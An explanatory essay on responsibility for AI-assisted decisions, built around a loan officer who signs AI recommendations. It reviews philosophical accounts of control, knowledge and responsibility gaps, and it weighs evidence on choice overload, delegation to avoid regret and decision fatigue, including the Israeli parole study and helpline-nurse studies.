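# Human responsibility in AI-assisted decisions: choice overload, decision fatigue and reliance on recommendations

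## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision that an AI system helped to make?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system scores, ranks, recommends or drafts, and a person formally decides. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives examples ranging from hospital software that warns clinicians of sepsis to judges who see an algorithm's output when deciding on parole. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject what the system proposes. Lawmakers and companies rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes and to answer for the ones they miss. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all asked whether reviewers can do this, and they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

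Suppose a loan officer receives 60 applications a day, each with an AI system's recommendation to approve or decline, and she signs every decision. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has eight minutes for each. She may open the applicant's file, and she may overrule the recommendation. One afternoon the system recommends declining a self-employed plumber's application because it has mistaken his irregular income for a falling one. The officer signs the decision, and the plumber is refused a loan he would have repaid.

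When an employee refuses a plumber's application after an AI system recommends "decline", her responsibility for the refusal can mean several things. Felt responsibility is how far she regards the outcome as her own doing. Conduct is the checking she actually did, and she may have read the whole file or only glanced at the word "decline". Attributed responsibility is how far other people, such as the plumber or her manager, hold her responsible. Accountability is her duty to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences. This definition of accountability follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. In his version, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies to public officials, an actor owes an explanation to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement.

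Any one of these can fall while the other three stay the same. If the officer gradually stops opening files, she is no longer checking the decisions, but she may still think of each refusal as hers, customers still see her signature, and the bank can still call her in to explain. She might instead read every file as carefully as ever, out of conscientiousness, but come to feel that the software decides and she merely signs. In that case, only her felt responsibility has fallen. If the bank rewrites its letters to open with a sentence about automated assessment, applicants may direct their anger at the software, even though the officer's work hasn't changed. And if the bank dissolves the committee that used to question officers about bad refusals, she loses only her accountability, because nobody with power over her now demands an explanation.

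Researchers can measure checking with a log of the files a person opened, but they usually measure felt responsibility with a questionnaire. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people who monitored a simulated delivery drone to rate their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. A high rating on such a scale would not show that a person had checked anything or that they deserved blame.

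### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praise or blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents them as each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and been aware of what she was doing (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). Writers on AI oversight tend to describe control in terms of causation. For Faas and colleagues, an overseer is responsible for a bad outcome only if she caused or contributed to it and understood why it happened and how she could have prevented it.

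The officer can click "approve" where the system recommends "decline", but this right to overrule gives her control only if she has the means to use it. She has little control if each override takes a written justification and a supervisor's countersignature while the queue keeps growing. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) takes up an existing argument that formally accountable people need enough knowledge, authority, resources and practical control to question, revise or suspend the process. It adds the theoretical proposition that when the people who authorise a decision can no longer see how it was reached, restoring that visibility reduces accountability risk more than adding another nominal approval.

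The knowledge condition is harder to apply. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To blame John, it seems, we have to suppose that he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the alternatives open to him, though some philosophers dispute the need to believe in alternatives. He seems to have an excuse if he took the button for a light switch, or if he knew that it started the treadmill but had no idea that Mary was on it. The officer resembles John in the second case. She knows that she is refusing a loan, that refusals hurt people, and that she could approve it, but she does not know that the man she is refusing would have repaid.

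Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems make this sort of ignorance likely because they rarely show signs of failure. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held his breath during a scan knows that the image will be poor, but an AI system's wrong "decline" looks exactly like a right one. Confidence ratings are an uncertain guide, since small changes to an input can produce a badly wrong output with a high rating.

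Still, the officer could have opened the file. Most philosophers think ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith calls the act that produces such ignorance a "benighting act". John's throwing away the instruction booklet unread is one example, and the officer's skipping the file is another. Zimmerman, Rosen and others apply the original test to this act too. They hold that she is to blame only if she was aware, when she skipped the file, that this was wrong and might leave her ignorant of something that mattered. An officer who drifted into skimming over six months may never have been aware of this, so on this view she may well have an excuse. Opponents object that anyone could then escape blame by not thinking about it. Some of them count beliefs a person holds but isn't thinking about at the time as awareness, and others require only that she could have become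 aware. On either view, the drifting officer would be hard to excuse. Even perfect evidence that reviewers check less would therefore not settle whether they are to blame for it.

Control and knowledge do not quite cover the problem of attention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as the ability to act autonomously and keep one's attention on the task. An officer may have the file open and full authority to overrule the system, but she lacks self-control in this sense if she cannot take in what she is reading. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on context, so it seems that one officer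 could meet the conditions for one application and fail to meet them for another on the same day.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the traditional way of dividing responsibility between manufacturer and operator. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what a device will do. An operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility, but if the device departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This division fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because its rules change during use in ways neither party can predict. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses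 a meeting, at considerable cost. Nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to be justly blamed, and Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought that society must either face the gap or give up such machines, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he considered the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the developers had built the system for places without an expert. If every machine could have one, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The loan officer plays the role of that expert, and her bank wants the machine anyway, presumably because it lets her get through 60 files. But his objection still has some force, because much of the time saved comes from her reading less, and the bank gains less the more thoroughly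 she verifies.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, and that learning machines did not create it. Bureaucracies have long divided decisions among so many people that no single person is culpable. The other three are gaps in moral accountability, where people cannot explain their own decisions to one another (the officer cannot tell the plumber why); in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency; and in active responsibility, where those who build or use a system do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. They also criticize those who dismiss the problem, such as Simpson and Müller, who argued that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable and that society accepts this if engineers took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody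 has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for AI.

The concept of a responsibility gap is disputed. The overview *Responsibility gaps* defines such gaps as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much strong intuitions demand. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

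Kiener (2024) replies more directly in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, whereas Matthias was worried about blame. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver may not dismiss the accident as nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he acknowledge his part and explain what care he took, and he owes them this even if the honest answer is short. This rests on John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing. If an autonomous system replaces the driver, engineers, testers, compliance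 officers, interface designers and users all have a part in what happens.

The loan officer plausibly belongs on such a list. Her role obliges her to guard against wrongful refusals and her signature helped to cause one, so she owes the plumber an explanation even if she read his file carefully. Kiener does not claim that his argument is conclusive, and Shoemaker, whose view he opposes, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable at all, because the accident reflects no judgement on the driver's part. The reply also leaves Matthias's own question, whom one may justly blame, largely unanswered. It also seems doubtful that the loan officer meets the requirement of having caused the harm if the bank would have sent the refusal whatever she did. People may still blame her. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone".

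Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, extend answerability to AI agents, which carry out long series of small actions with no obvious point for a person to sign off. They base this on the earlier opportunity to take precautions: the person who sets the agent's rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human must answer for what follows, whether or not they are at fault. They also distinguish an oversight role that someone actually carries out from one that exists only as a formal assignment. By the same reasoning, answerability at the bank extends beyond the officer to whoever set the workload at 60.

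All of these arguments start from a harm, but in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) describes a loss that remains even when the decision is correct. Her cases are graver than a loan, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, and she argues that the people affected deserve a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them. If a view like Susienka's were extended to lending, a loan officer who signed a correct refusal without reading it would have failed the applicant, even though she had made no error for which anyone could call her to account.

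### From a score to an automated decision

How much the loan officer has left to decide depends on what the system gives her. If it gives a score, such as an estimated 12 per cent chance of default, someone must still judge how much risk is too much. A ranking orders the day's applicants by how safe they look, but leaves open whether the bank should lend to the person at the top. With a single recommendation, the officer sees only "approve" or "decline", because someone at the bank has already chosen the cut-off. If the system sends a refusal without her involvement, the decision is fully automated and no longer AI-assisted.

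Each step towards automation moves some judgement from the loan officer to people she may never meet. Susienka gives the example of a credit system whose designers care less about assessing each applicant correctly than about keeping the bank away from risky borrowers, even if that excludes some safe ones. An officer who takes "decline" to mean "this man will not repay" has misunderstood it, and lacks relevant knowledge even though she has read everything on her screen. Ji (2026) argues more generally, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that scores and thresholds determine what counts as merit, need or risk before anyone chooses, so a choice can be hollow even when there are many options.

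People also don't always use a system's output in the role its designers intended. Susienka notes that COMPAS, a program that scores offenders in the United States to predict whether they will reoffend, has often been used as a stand-alone tool, although it was never meant to be. The loan officer can cause the same change on her own if she accepts all 60 recommendations every day, because the bank's decisions are then the same as they would be without her.

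### The explanation to test

Why would someone with the power to overrule, and a file she could open, stop using either? A familiar explanation joins two older claims from psychology to two about AI:

1. Large option sets burden people. An option set is the range of alternatives a person sees when deciding, and the psychologist Barry Schwartz's "paradox of choice" is the claim that beyond some point more of them leave people worse off.
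2. Making many decisions tires people, so that the effort or quality of later decisions declines. This is decision fatigue.
3. Burdened or tired people lean on the AI system.
4. Leaning on it lowers both their checking and their felt responsibility.

Each link in this account needs its own evidence, even though the account is easy to believe of an officer on her 55th application.

To test whether large option sets burden people, researchers have to vary the number of options and hold everything else fixed. The officer is a poor example because she makes 60 decisions with two options each. A recruiter choosing one candidate from 60 would be a better one. To test for fatigue, researchers have to compare similar cases early and late in a sequence. If the bank sends the officer the complicated files after lunch, her afternoon decisions will look worse even if she isn't tired.

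A tired officer does not necessarily rely more on the system. She might instead refuse every applicant or leave the hard files until tomorrow. A careful reviewer will agree with a good system most of the time, so agreement alone is not a sign of neglect. Careful and neglectful reviewers respond differently when a recommendation is wrong, so experimenters have to know which recommendations are wrong and often plant the errors themselves. They also need to measure felt responsibility separately, because an officer who has stopped checking may still think of the decisions as hers.

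The claim about checking could also be true even if the claims before it are all false. People might check less simply because an answer is already on the screen, even when they are rested and have few options. This tendency is known as automation bias. In that case, a shorter queue would have done little to help the plumber.

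## Do larger sets of options make people choose worse?

The idea that more options can do harm is famous largely because of a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). They set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian supermarket, sometimes with six exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off a jar. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40 per cent at the small one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the small one.

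The table with 24 jams may have attracted curious people who never meant to buy. Counting everyone who walked past largely addresses this concern. About 12 in every 100 bought jam when there were six kinds, and about two in every 100 did when there were 24.

Iyengar and Lepper found something similar with chocolates. People who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six, but they found it harder and more frustrating and liked their chosen chocolate less (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers offered to pay them in chocolates or money, 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, against 48 per cent of those who had chosen from six. In another study, 74 per cent of students given six essay topics handed in an essay, against 60 per cent of those given 30, and the students given six topics wrote better essays.

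These are different kinds of harm. A recruiter with 60 applicants might hire nobody, hire someone and feel unhappy about it, or hire the wrong person. Her employer probably cares most about the last, but experiments on choice overload rarely measure it, because choices such as which jam to buy have no correct answer. The essay study comes closest, since the researchers judged the essays by a standard other than the chooser's satisfaction.

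### Schwartz's argument

Standard economic theory implies that extra options cannot make a person worse off, because she can ignore them. In *The Paradox of Choice* (2004), Schwartz argued that people cannot easily ignore them, and gave several reasons why a longer list might leave the recruiter less happy with her choice.

Someone choosing among applicants has to compare them. Six applicants make 15 possible pairs, and 60 make 1,770. The best applicants also tend to be closer in quality in a large pool, so comparing them is harder. Someone who gives up on comparing everyone may worry about having missed the best one.

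Choosing also has an opportunity cost, the value of what the chooser gives up. When a manager hires from a pool of six candidates, the runner-up may be clearly weaker than the person she hires. In a pool of 60, the runner-up is probably almost as good and has some strengths the new employee lacks. Thinking about those strengths makes the new employee look worse.

With sixty applicants, she also expects to find somebody outstanding, so the person she hires could be better than anyone in the smaller pool and still disappoint her.

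Finally, she has nobody else to blame if the hire goes badly. She could blame a poor pool if there had been only two applicants, but among 60 there was very likely someone better whom she turned down.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) discusses most of these mechanisms but also the advantages of large sets. A larger set is more likely to contain something that suits the chooser, saves her from searching elsewhere and gives her a better idea of the range of quality. If overload were common, shops could sell more by stocking fewer products. In studies of real sales, cutting the number of products sometimes increased sales, but in many cases sales fell or stayed the same.

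Schwartz gives reasons to expect some harm from larger sets of options, but his argument cannot show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The jam study is also a poor test of his claim about self-blame, because nearly everyone at the large table bought no jam and so had no purchase to regret.

### The meta-analyses

Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the original results. Scheibehenne ran the jam study with 504 participants in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Greifeneder found none with exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect.

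Scheibehenne and his co-authors then collected every experiment they could find in which researchers had varied the number of options and randomly assigned people to them. They found 50 experiments, with 63 conditions and 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The researchers included 16 unpublished manuscripts, which was sensible because published articles were somewhat more likely to report overload.

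The meta-analysis reports each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive value here means people did better with fewer options. The jam study's effect was 0.77, but the average across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. This is strong evidence against even a small average effect in experiments like these.

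The near-zero average effect is weak evidence that the number of options never matters. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.35 (a variance of 0.12). If the true effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 95 per cent of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70. More options would then help considerably in some settings and do considerable harm in others.

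One can see this happening inside single experiments. The effects below all come from the data that Scheibehenne and colleagues assembled:

| Product | Sets compared | Condition in which more options seemed to help | Condition in which more options hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | People with a clear idea of what they wanted (−0.36) | People without one (0.72) |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | Pencils differing in one attribute (−0.12) | Pencils differing in six (0.81) |
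| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Players described by four attributes (−0.28) | Players described by nine (0.54) |

Averaging the figures for MP3 players gives 0.13, which describes neither group. But these samples were small, and no single benefit in the table is large enough to rule out chance. The benefit for people who know what they want has stronger support, because Alexander Chernev, the chocolate researcher, found it in three studies and it also appeared across the whole data set. Some of the other evidence for "more is better" is of doubtful relevance because it comes from experiments that counted how many jelly beans people ate.

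Scheibehenne and colleagues could not find any set of conditions that reliably produced overload. Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, said that they had identified four factors that make it more likely. They used 99 observations from 7,202 people. The factors were:

- **Choice set complexity:** how hard the options are to rank, for example because many are attractive and none is clearly best.
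- **Decision task difficulty:** the demands of the task itself, such as time pressure or many attributes per option.
- **Preference uncertainty:** how unsure people are about what they want.
- **Decision goal:** whether people want to settle on something with little effort, or are only browsing.

Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of set size was statistically significant.

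This does not really contradict the average of 0.02, because a plain average depends on which experiments researchers ran. If half the experiments had tested experts with simple products and half had tested novices with complicated ones, the average could be zero even though set size affected both groups. An analysis that includes the four factors can estimate the effect on novices. Still, the factors came from the same literature that the analysis used to test them, so predicting the results of new experiments would be more convincing.

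Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option were equally good, interchangeable measures of overload. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that overload varied substantially with the measure as well as with the four factors. (The journal's web page dates this paper to January 2025, but its copyright is 2017.) Böckenholt worked on both papers. The 2017 model allows for similarities among results from the same paper, study or group of people. If its results are right, a finding that people put off choosing from large sets is weak evidence about whether they would regret their choices.

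### Why the same experiment can give opposite results

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer a different explanation for the conflict. People generally prefer having a few options to having only one. If too many options also do harm, satisfaction must rise to a turning point and then fall as the set grows, forming an inverted U. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so their results depend on where those sizes fall on the curve.

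Suppose, for illustration, that a shopper's satisfaction with *n* jams is −(*n* − *t*)², where *t* is her turning point. A novice with a turning point of 10 scores −16 with six jams and −196 with 24. An expert with a turning point of 20 has the reverse scores. An experiment with equal numbers of novices and experts would find no average difference between six jams and 24. It would also find no difference if every shopper's turning point were 15, because six and 24 are equally far from 15, even though every shopper would be happier with 15 jams than with either.

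Zhang and Xu distinguish factors that change the curve's steepness from factors that move its turning point. Familiarity with the products probably moves the turning point to the right, because people who know the products can assess more of them before tiring. Time pressure probably moves it to the left. Zhang and Xu argue, using mathematics and simulations, that a particular pattern of conflicting results can arise only if the curve is an inverted U and its turning point moves substantially between studies. They report finding this pattern in the published experiments and conclude that choice overload is real.

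Zhang and Xu's argument is clever, but the evidence for it is indirect, because an experiment with only two set sizes cannot show a curve. A few experiments have used many set sizes, which is a better test. Shah and Wolford, for instance, offered people between two and 20 pens, in steps of two. Zhang and Xu's account also makes it hard to give practical advice. If the turning point depends on the person and the task, no single number of options is right for a shop or a recruiter.

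A recent experiment suggests that it is hard to predict who will be overwhelmed by a large set of options. Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, offered 652 people one, four or 16 mental health exercises, which they could decline. People offered several exercises had more than three times the odds of doing one as those offered a single exercise. Anxious participants seemed to get more out of the exercise they chose when they had 16 to choose from, although Yeung and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They had expected 16 options to be too much for this group.

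The first claim in the explanation holds for the recruiter only under certain conditions. She is likely to struggle if the 60 applicants differ in many ways, none stands out, she isn't sure what the job requires and she has to decide by five o'clock. If she knows exactly what she needs, 60 applicants may well be better than six.

### Regret as a reason to hand over the choice

Having to answer for a choice probably makes choice overload worse. Misuraca and colleagues found that people who must justify a particular choice to others tend to prefer smaller sets, and that they put off deciding more often when the set is large. People can avoid being at fault by putting off the decision or by giving it to somebody else.

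Steffel and Williams tested this in eight experiments in *Delegating Decisions*. They distinguish disappointment, which people feel when things turn out worse than they hoped, whoever caused it, from regret, which people feel when they think the poor result was their own doing. Handing over a choice might spare people regret, though it cannot guarantee a better result.

They first checked whether people expect delegation to have this effect. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined disliking an ice cream that they had either chosen themselves or asked the server, Jenny, to choose. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen and 4.52 if Jenny had. They rated Jenny's at 1.69 and 3.27 respectively. Delegating therefore made people feel less responsible, but they still held themselves more responsible than Jenny for a flavour she had picked.

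In the experiments that followed, people were more likely to let someone else choose when the choice was difficult. Students who were offered free earphones let the experimenter choose 28 per cent of the time when the two pairs were similar, and 11 per cent when they were clearly different. Only one of these early experiments varied the number of options. It offered 200 volunteers a jelly bean to taste, and 28 per cent of those given a menu of 25 flavours let the experimenter choose, compared with 17 per cent of those given a menu of five. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The two groups liked their jelly beans equally well.

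The evidence that difficult choices lead people to delegate is thus better than the evidence that large sets do. In another experiment, 296 students imagined having a neck injury and deciding whether to have surgery. Steffel and Williams described the same options to some of them in plain language and to others in medical jargon. Twenty per cent of those who read the plain version left the decision to the doctor, compared with 38 per cent of those who read the jargon. The students who read the jargon also seem to have paid less attention, as 41 per cent of them answered all three questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the others. In a pretest where nobody could delegate and the questions were on the same page as the scenario, the figures were 86 and 91 per cent. Being able to leave the decision to a doctor may have made people read less carefully, but moving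 the questions to another page could also explain much of the drop.

To examine whether people delegate simply to save effort, Steffel and Williams asked 815 people to choose a new doctor. Some imagined that the choice was binding for a year, and others that they could switch freely. People delegated more when the choice was difficult (44 per cent, against 29 per cent when it was easier), and making it binding made no reliable difference. This counts against the idea that people delegate only what they don't care about, but not decisively, because the binding choice seemed only slightly more important to them (4.93 against 4.56 out of seven). In a later experiment in the series, anticipated regret predicted whether people delegated difficult choices, but anticipated disappointment did not.

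A choice can also be painful when there are only two options. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after life support was limited or withdrawn. In the nine American cases the parents had made the decision, and in the ten French cases the doctors had. Guilt and self-blame were common among the American parents, one of whom said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt.

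The hospitals also differed in that French doctors gave parents less information and American parents dealt with more changes of staff. Botti and her co-authors therefore ran experiments in which people imagined being the parents of a premature baby called Julie. In one, they randomly assigned 177 students either to make the decision about Julie's treatment or to have the doctors make it. According to Medical Xpress' *Tragic choices* (2009), a press release about the research, people who chose felt worse than people who did not, even though they were more confident in the decision. They felt better when the doctors presented withdrawal as "the only thing to do". Botti and her co-authors explain this by perceived causality, meaning that a death hurts people less when they see themselves less as its cause.

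Still, the people who chose disliked having to decide, and those who didn't choose disliked leaving the decision to the doctors. The French parents also wanted to know what was happening to their children, even when they were relieved not to decide.

The loan officer, who can only approve or decline, could have the same motive for handing over a choice as someone facing 60 options. She also chooses for other people, which makes delegation more attractive. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes other research by Steffel in which people were more likely to delegate a reservation when it was for their boss than when it was for themselves, whether or not the boss would know who had made it. But they avoided delegating if they would still be officially responsible for the result, as the loan officer is when she signs. If she behaved like these participants,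 she would have little reason to delegate the decision, so a wish to avoid official blame cannot easily explain why she would follow the system's recommendation.

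## Does making many decisions make later ones worse?

The loan officer chooses between only two options each time, so she is unlikely to suffer from choice overload, but making 60 decisions a day could still cause decision fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define decision fatigue purely as a decline in effort, which need not mean a decline in quality. An officer who has read 40 files that day may put in less effort because she has become quicker at spotting what matters.

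The idea goes back to psychologist Roy Baumeister's strength model of self-control. In this model, people draw on a limited mental resource whenever they resist a temptation, suppress a habit or make a hard choice, which leaves less for whatever comes next. Psychologists call the result ego depletion. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) cites a study of German car buyers who chose their car's features one after another. Buyers accepted the manufacturer's standard option more often towards the end, particularly after choosing among many alternatives. If depletion is the reason, large option sets and long sequences of decisions worsen each other's effects.

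Decision fatigue is easy to confuse with sleepiness, heavy workload and loss of vigilance, but it should depend on how many decisions a person has already made. An officer who slept for four hours is sleepy when she opens her first file. An officer with 30 open applications and a ringing phone has a heavy workload, even at nine in the morning. Someone who watches a screen for a rare alarm, as some supervisors of AI systems do, can lose vigilance while making hardly any decisions. People also get sleepier and busier as the day goes on, so researchers cannot separate decision fatigue from these other problems just by comparing mornings with afternoons.

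### The parole study

The most famous evidence comes from eight Israeli judges. Danziger and his co-authors collected 1,112 of their rulings from 50 days of hearings, mostly on requests for parole. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped twice to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the meal.

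Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest decision, which is to keep the prisoner in prison. Refusals took less time than approvals (5.2 minutes against 7.4) and had shorter written verdicts (47 words against 90). The decline in approvals persisted after they accounted for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether a rehabilitation programme was available to the prisoner. The number of cases a judge had heard also predicted refusals better than the number of minutes the judge had been sitting. This would suggest that people tire from making decisions rather than from the passage of time, but the two numbers rose together so closely that the comparison is weak.

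The decline is evidence of fatigue only if the prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the judges chose when to eat without knowing the details of the next case, and the order of cases depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, checked this by collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing people who took part in the hearings, including three lawyers and a judge. They concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but they did not say whether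 it was as steep.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) shows that a judge who never tires could also produce much the same curve. Suppose she wants to eat at noon and avoids starting a case she can't finish by then. Approvals take longer than refusals, so she is more likely to put off a case that will end in approval. About 36 of every 100 cases do. Glöckner calculated that with five minutes left, only 12 per cent of these would fit, against 46 per cent of refusals. That is about four approvals and 29 refusals, so only about one in eight of the cases she could still hear would be approved. After lunch she starts with the long case she put off, which helps to explain why approvals jump.

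This judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, which Glöckner thinks she could get from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. When he simulated a judge with no foresight at all, the decline disappeared. It came back when he let each ruling resemble the one before and dropped the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. His simulations show that planning could have caused much of the decline, but they cannot show that the Israeli judges planned this way.

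Two of the original researchers have since collected more rulings from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole decisions without dropping the last cases, and approvals fell from 60 per cent to around 30. They report that lawyers do not explain the decline and that they found little sign of the planning Glöckner described. This makes it more likely that a prisoner's place in the queue affected the ruling, though by much less than the original figures suggested. But they describe the queue differently, reporting that officials said the prison service set the order at random and that only about 40 per cent of the prisoners had a lawyer whose arrival could have affected it. They also accept that hunger or bad moods could have caused the decline.

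Even if the judges were tired when they made their late decisions, the worse decisions may have been the ones after breakfast, which could have been too lenient. Meier and colleagues estimate that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison, which suggests that many of the late refusals were mistakes. However, their estimate assumes that the order of cases was arbitrary, so anyone who doubts the parole study because they question that assumption has the same reason to doubt the estimate.

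### Laboratory tests of ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on ego depletion, a theory that has fared badly. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second demanding task. If self-control uses up a limited resource, the group that started with the harder version should do worse on the second task.

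In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, run in 23 laboratories with 2,142 people. Glöckner reports that the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tried again with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, which was also not significant.

A few minutes of exertion in an experiment is very different from a day spent reading loan applications, so the officer's 55th decision could still be worse than her fifth. The results mainly count against depletion as the explanation. Glöckner calculated that the original decline among the judges was 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect in psychology. A process with a barely detectable effect in the laboratory is unlikely to have caused all of that decline.

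### Nurses on the telephone

Nurses on medical helplines are useful to study because they take calls one after another and make a similar decision at the end of each. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses in Scotland. The odds that a nurse would arrange for a caller to be seen the same day rose by 5.5 per cent with each call she had taken since her last break. From just after one break to just before the next, the odds rose by 49 per cent on average. If a nurse arranged this for 50 callers in 100 just after a break, she would arrange it for about 60 in 100 just before the next. The total number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

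Same-day referral is the safest choice for the caller, but it uses up appointments. The later decisions were more cautious, but not obviously worse.

Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. Maier and colleagues found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative, and 45 per cent of the tests of decision fatigue in them gave a significant result. If fatigue had no effect and researchers reported every test, only about 5 per cent would be significant by chance. But researchers in this field define fatigue inconsistently and often decide what counts as a sign of it after seeing the data, so a researcher looking for fatigue can find it in almost any trend. For example, a doctor who prescribes more drugs in the afternoon and a surgeon who schedules fewer operations could both be described as taking the easy way out.

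Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) removed most of this freedom in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They first explored 203,100 judgements by nurses on a Swedish helpline to decide exactly what to test and which calls to include. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the new data for the test, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

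On this helpline, nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). Andersson and his colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint. They tested both predictions in two ways:

- **Overlapping shifts.** In the afternoon, nurses who had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls sat alongside nurses who had worked for about half an hour and taken four. This comparison used 9,648 calls.
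- **Breaks.** They compared at least five calls in quick succession before a break of eight to 40 minutes with at least five after it. This comparison used 4,940 calls.

Neither prediction held up. Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect.

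The design deals with the main weaknesses of earlier studies. Incoming calls went to nurses in a practically random order, so tired and fresh nurses heard from the same kinds of patients at the same time of day. The time of day matters because people who ring at midnight may well be sicker, and their local clinic is closed. These differences, rather than fatigue, could explain why nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 per cent at around midnight.

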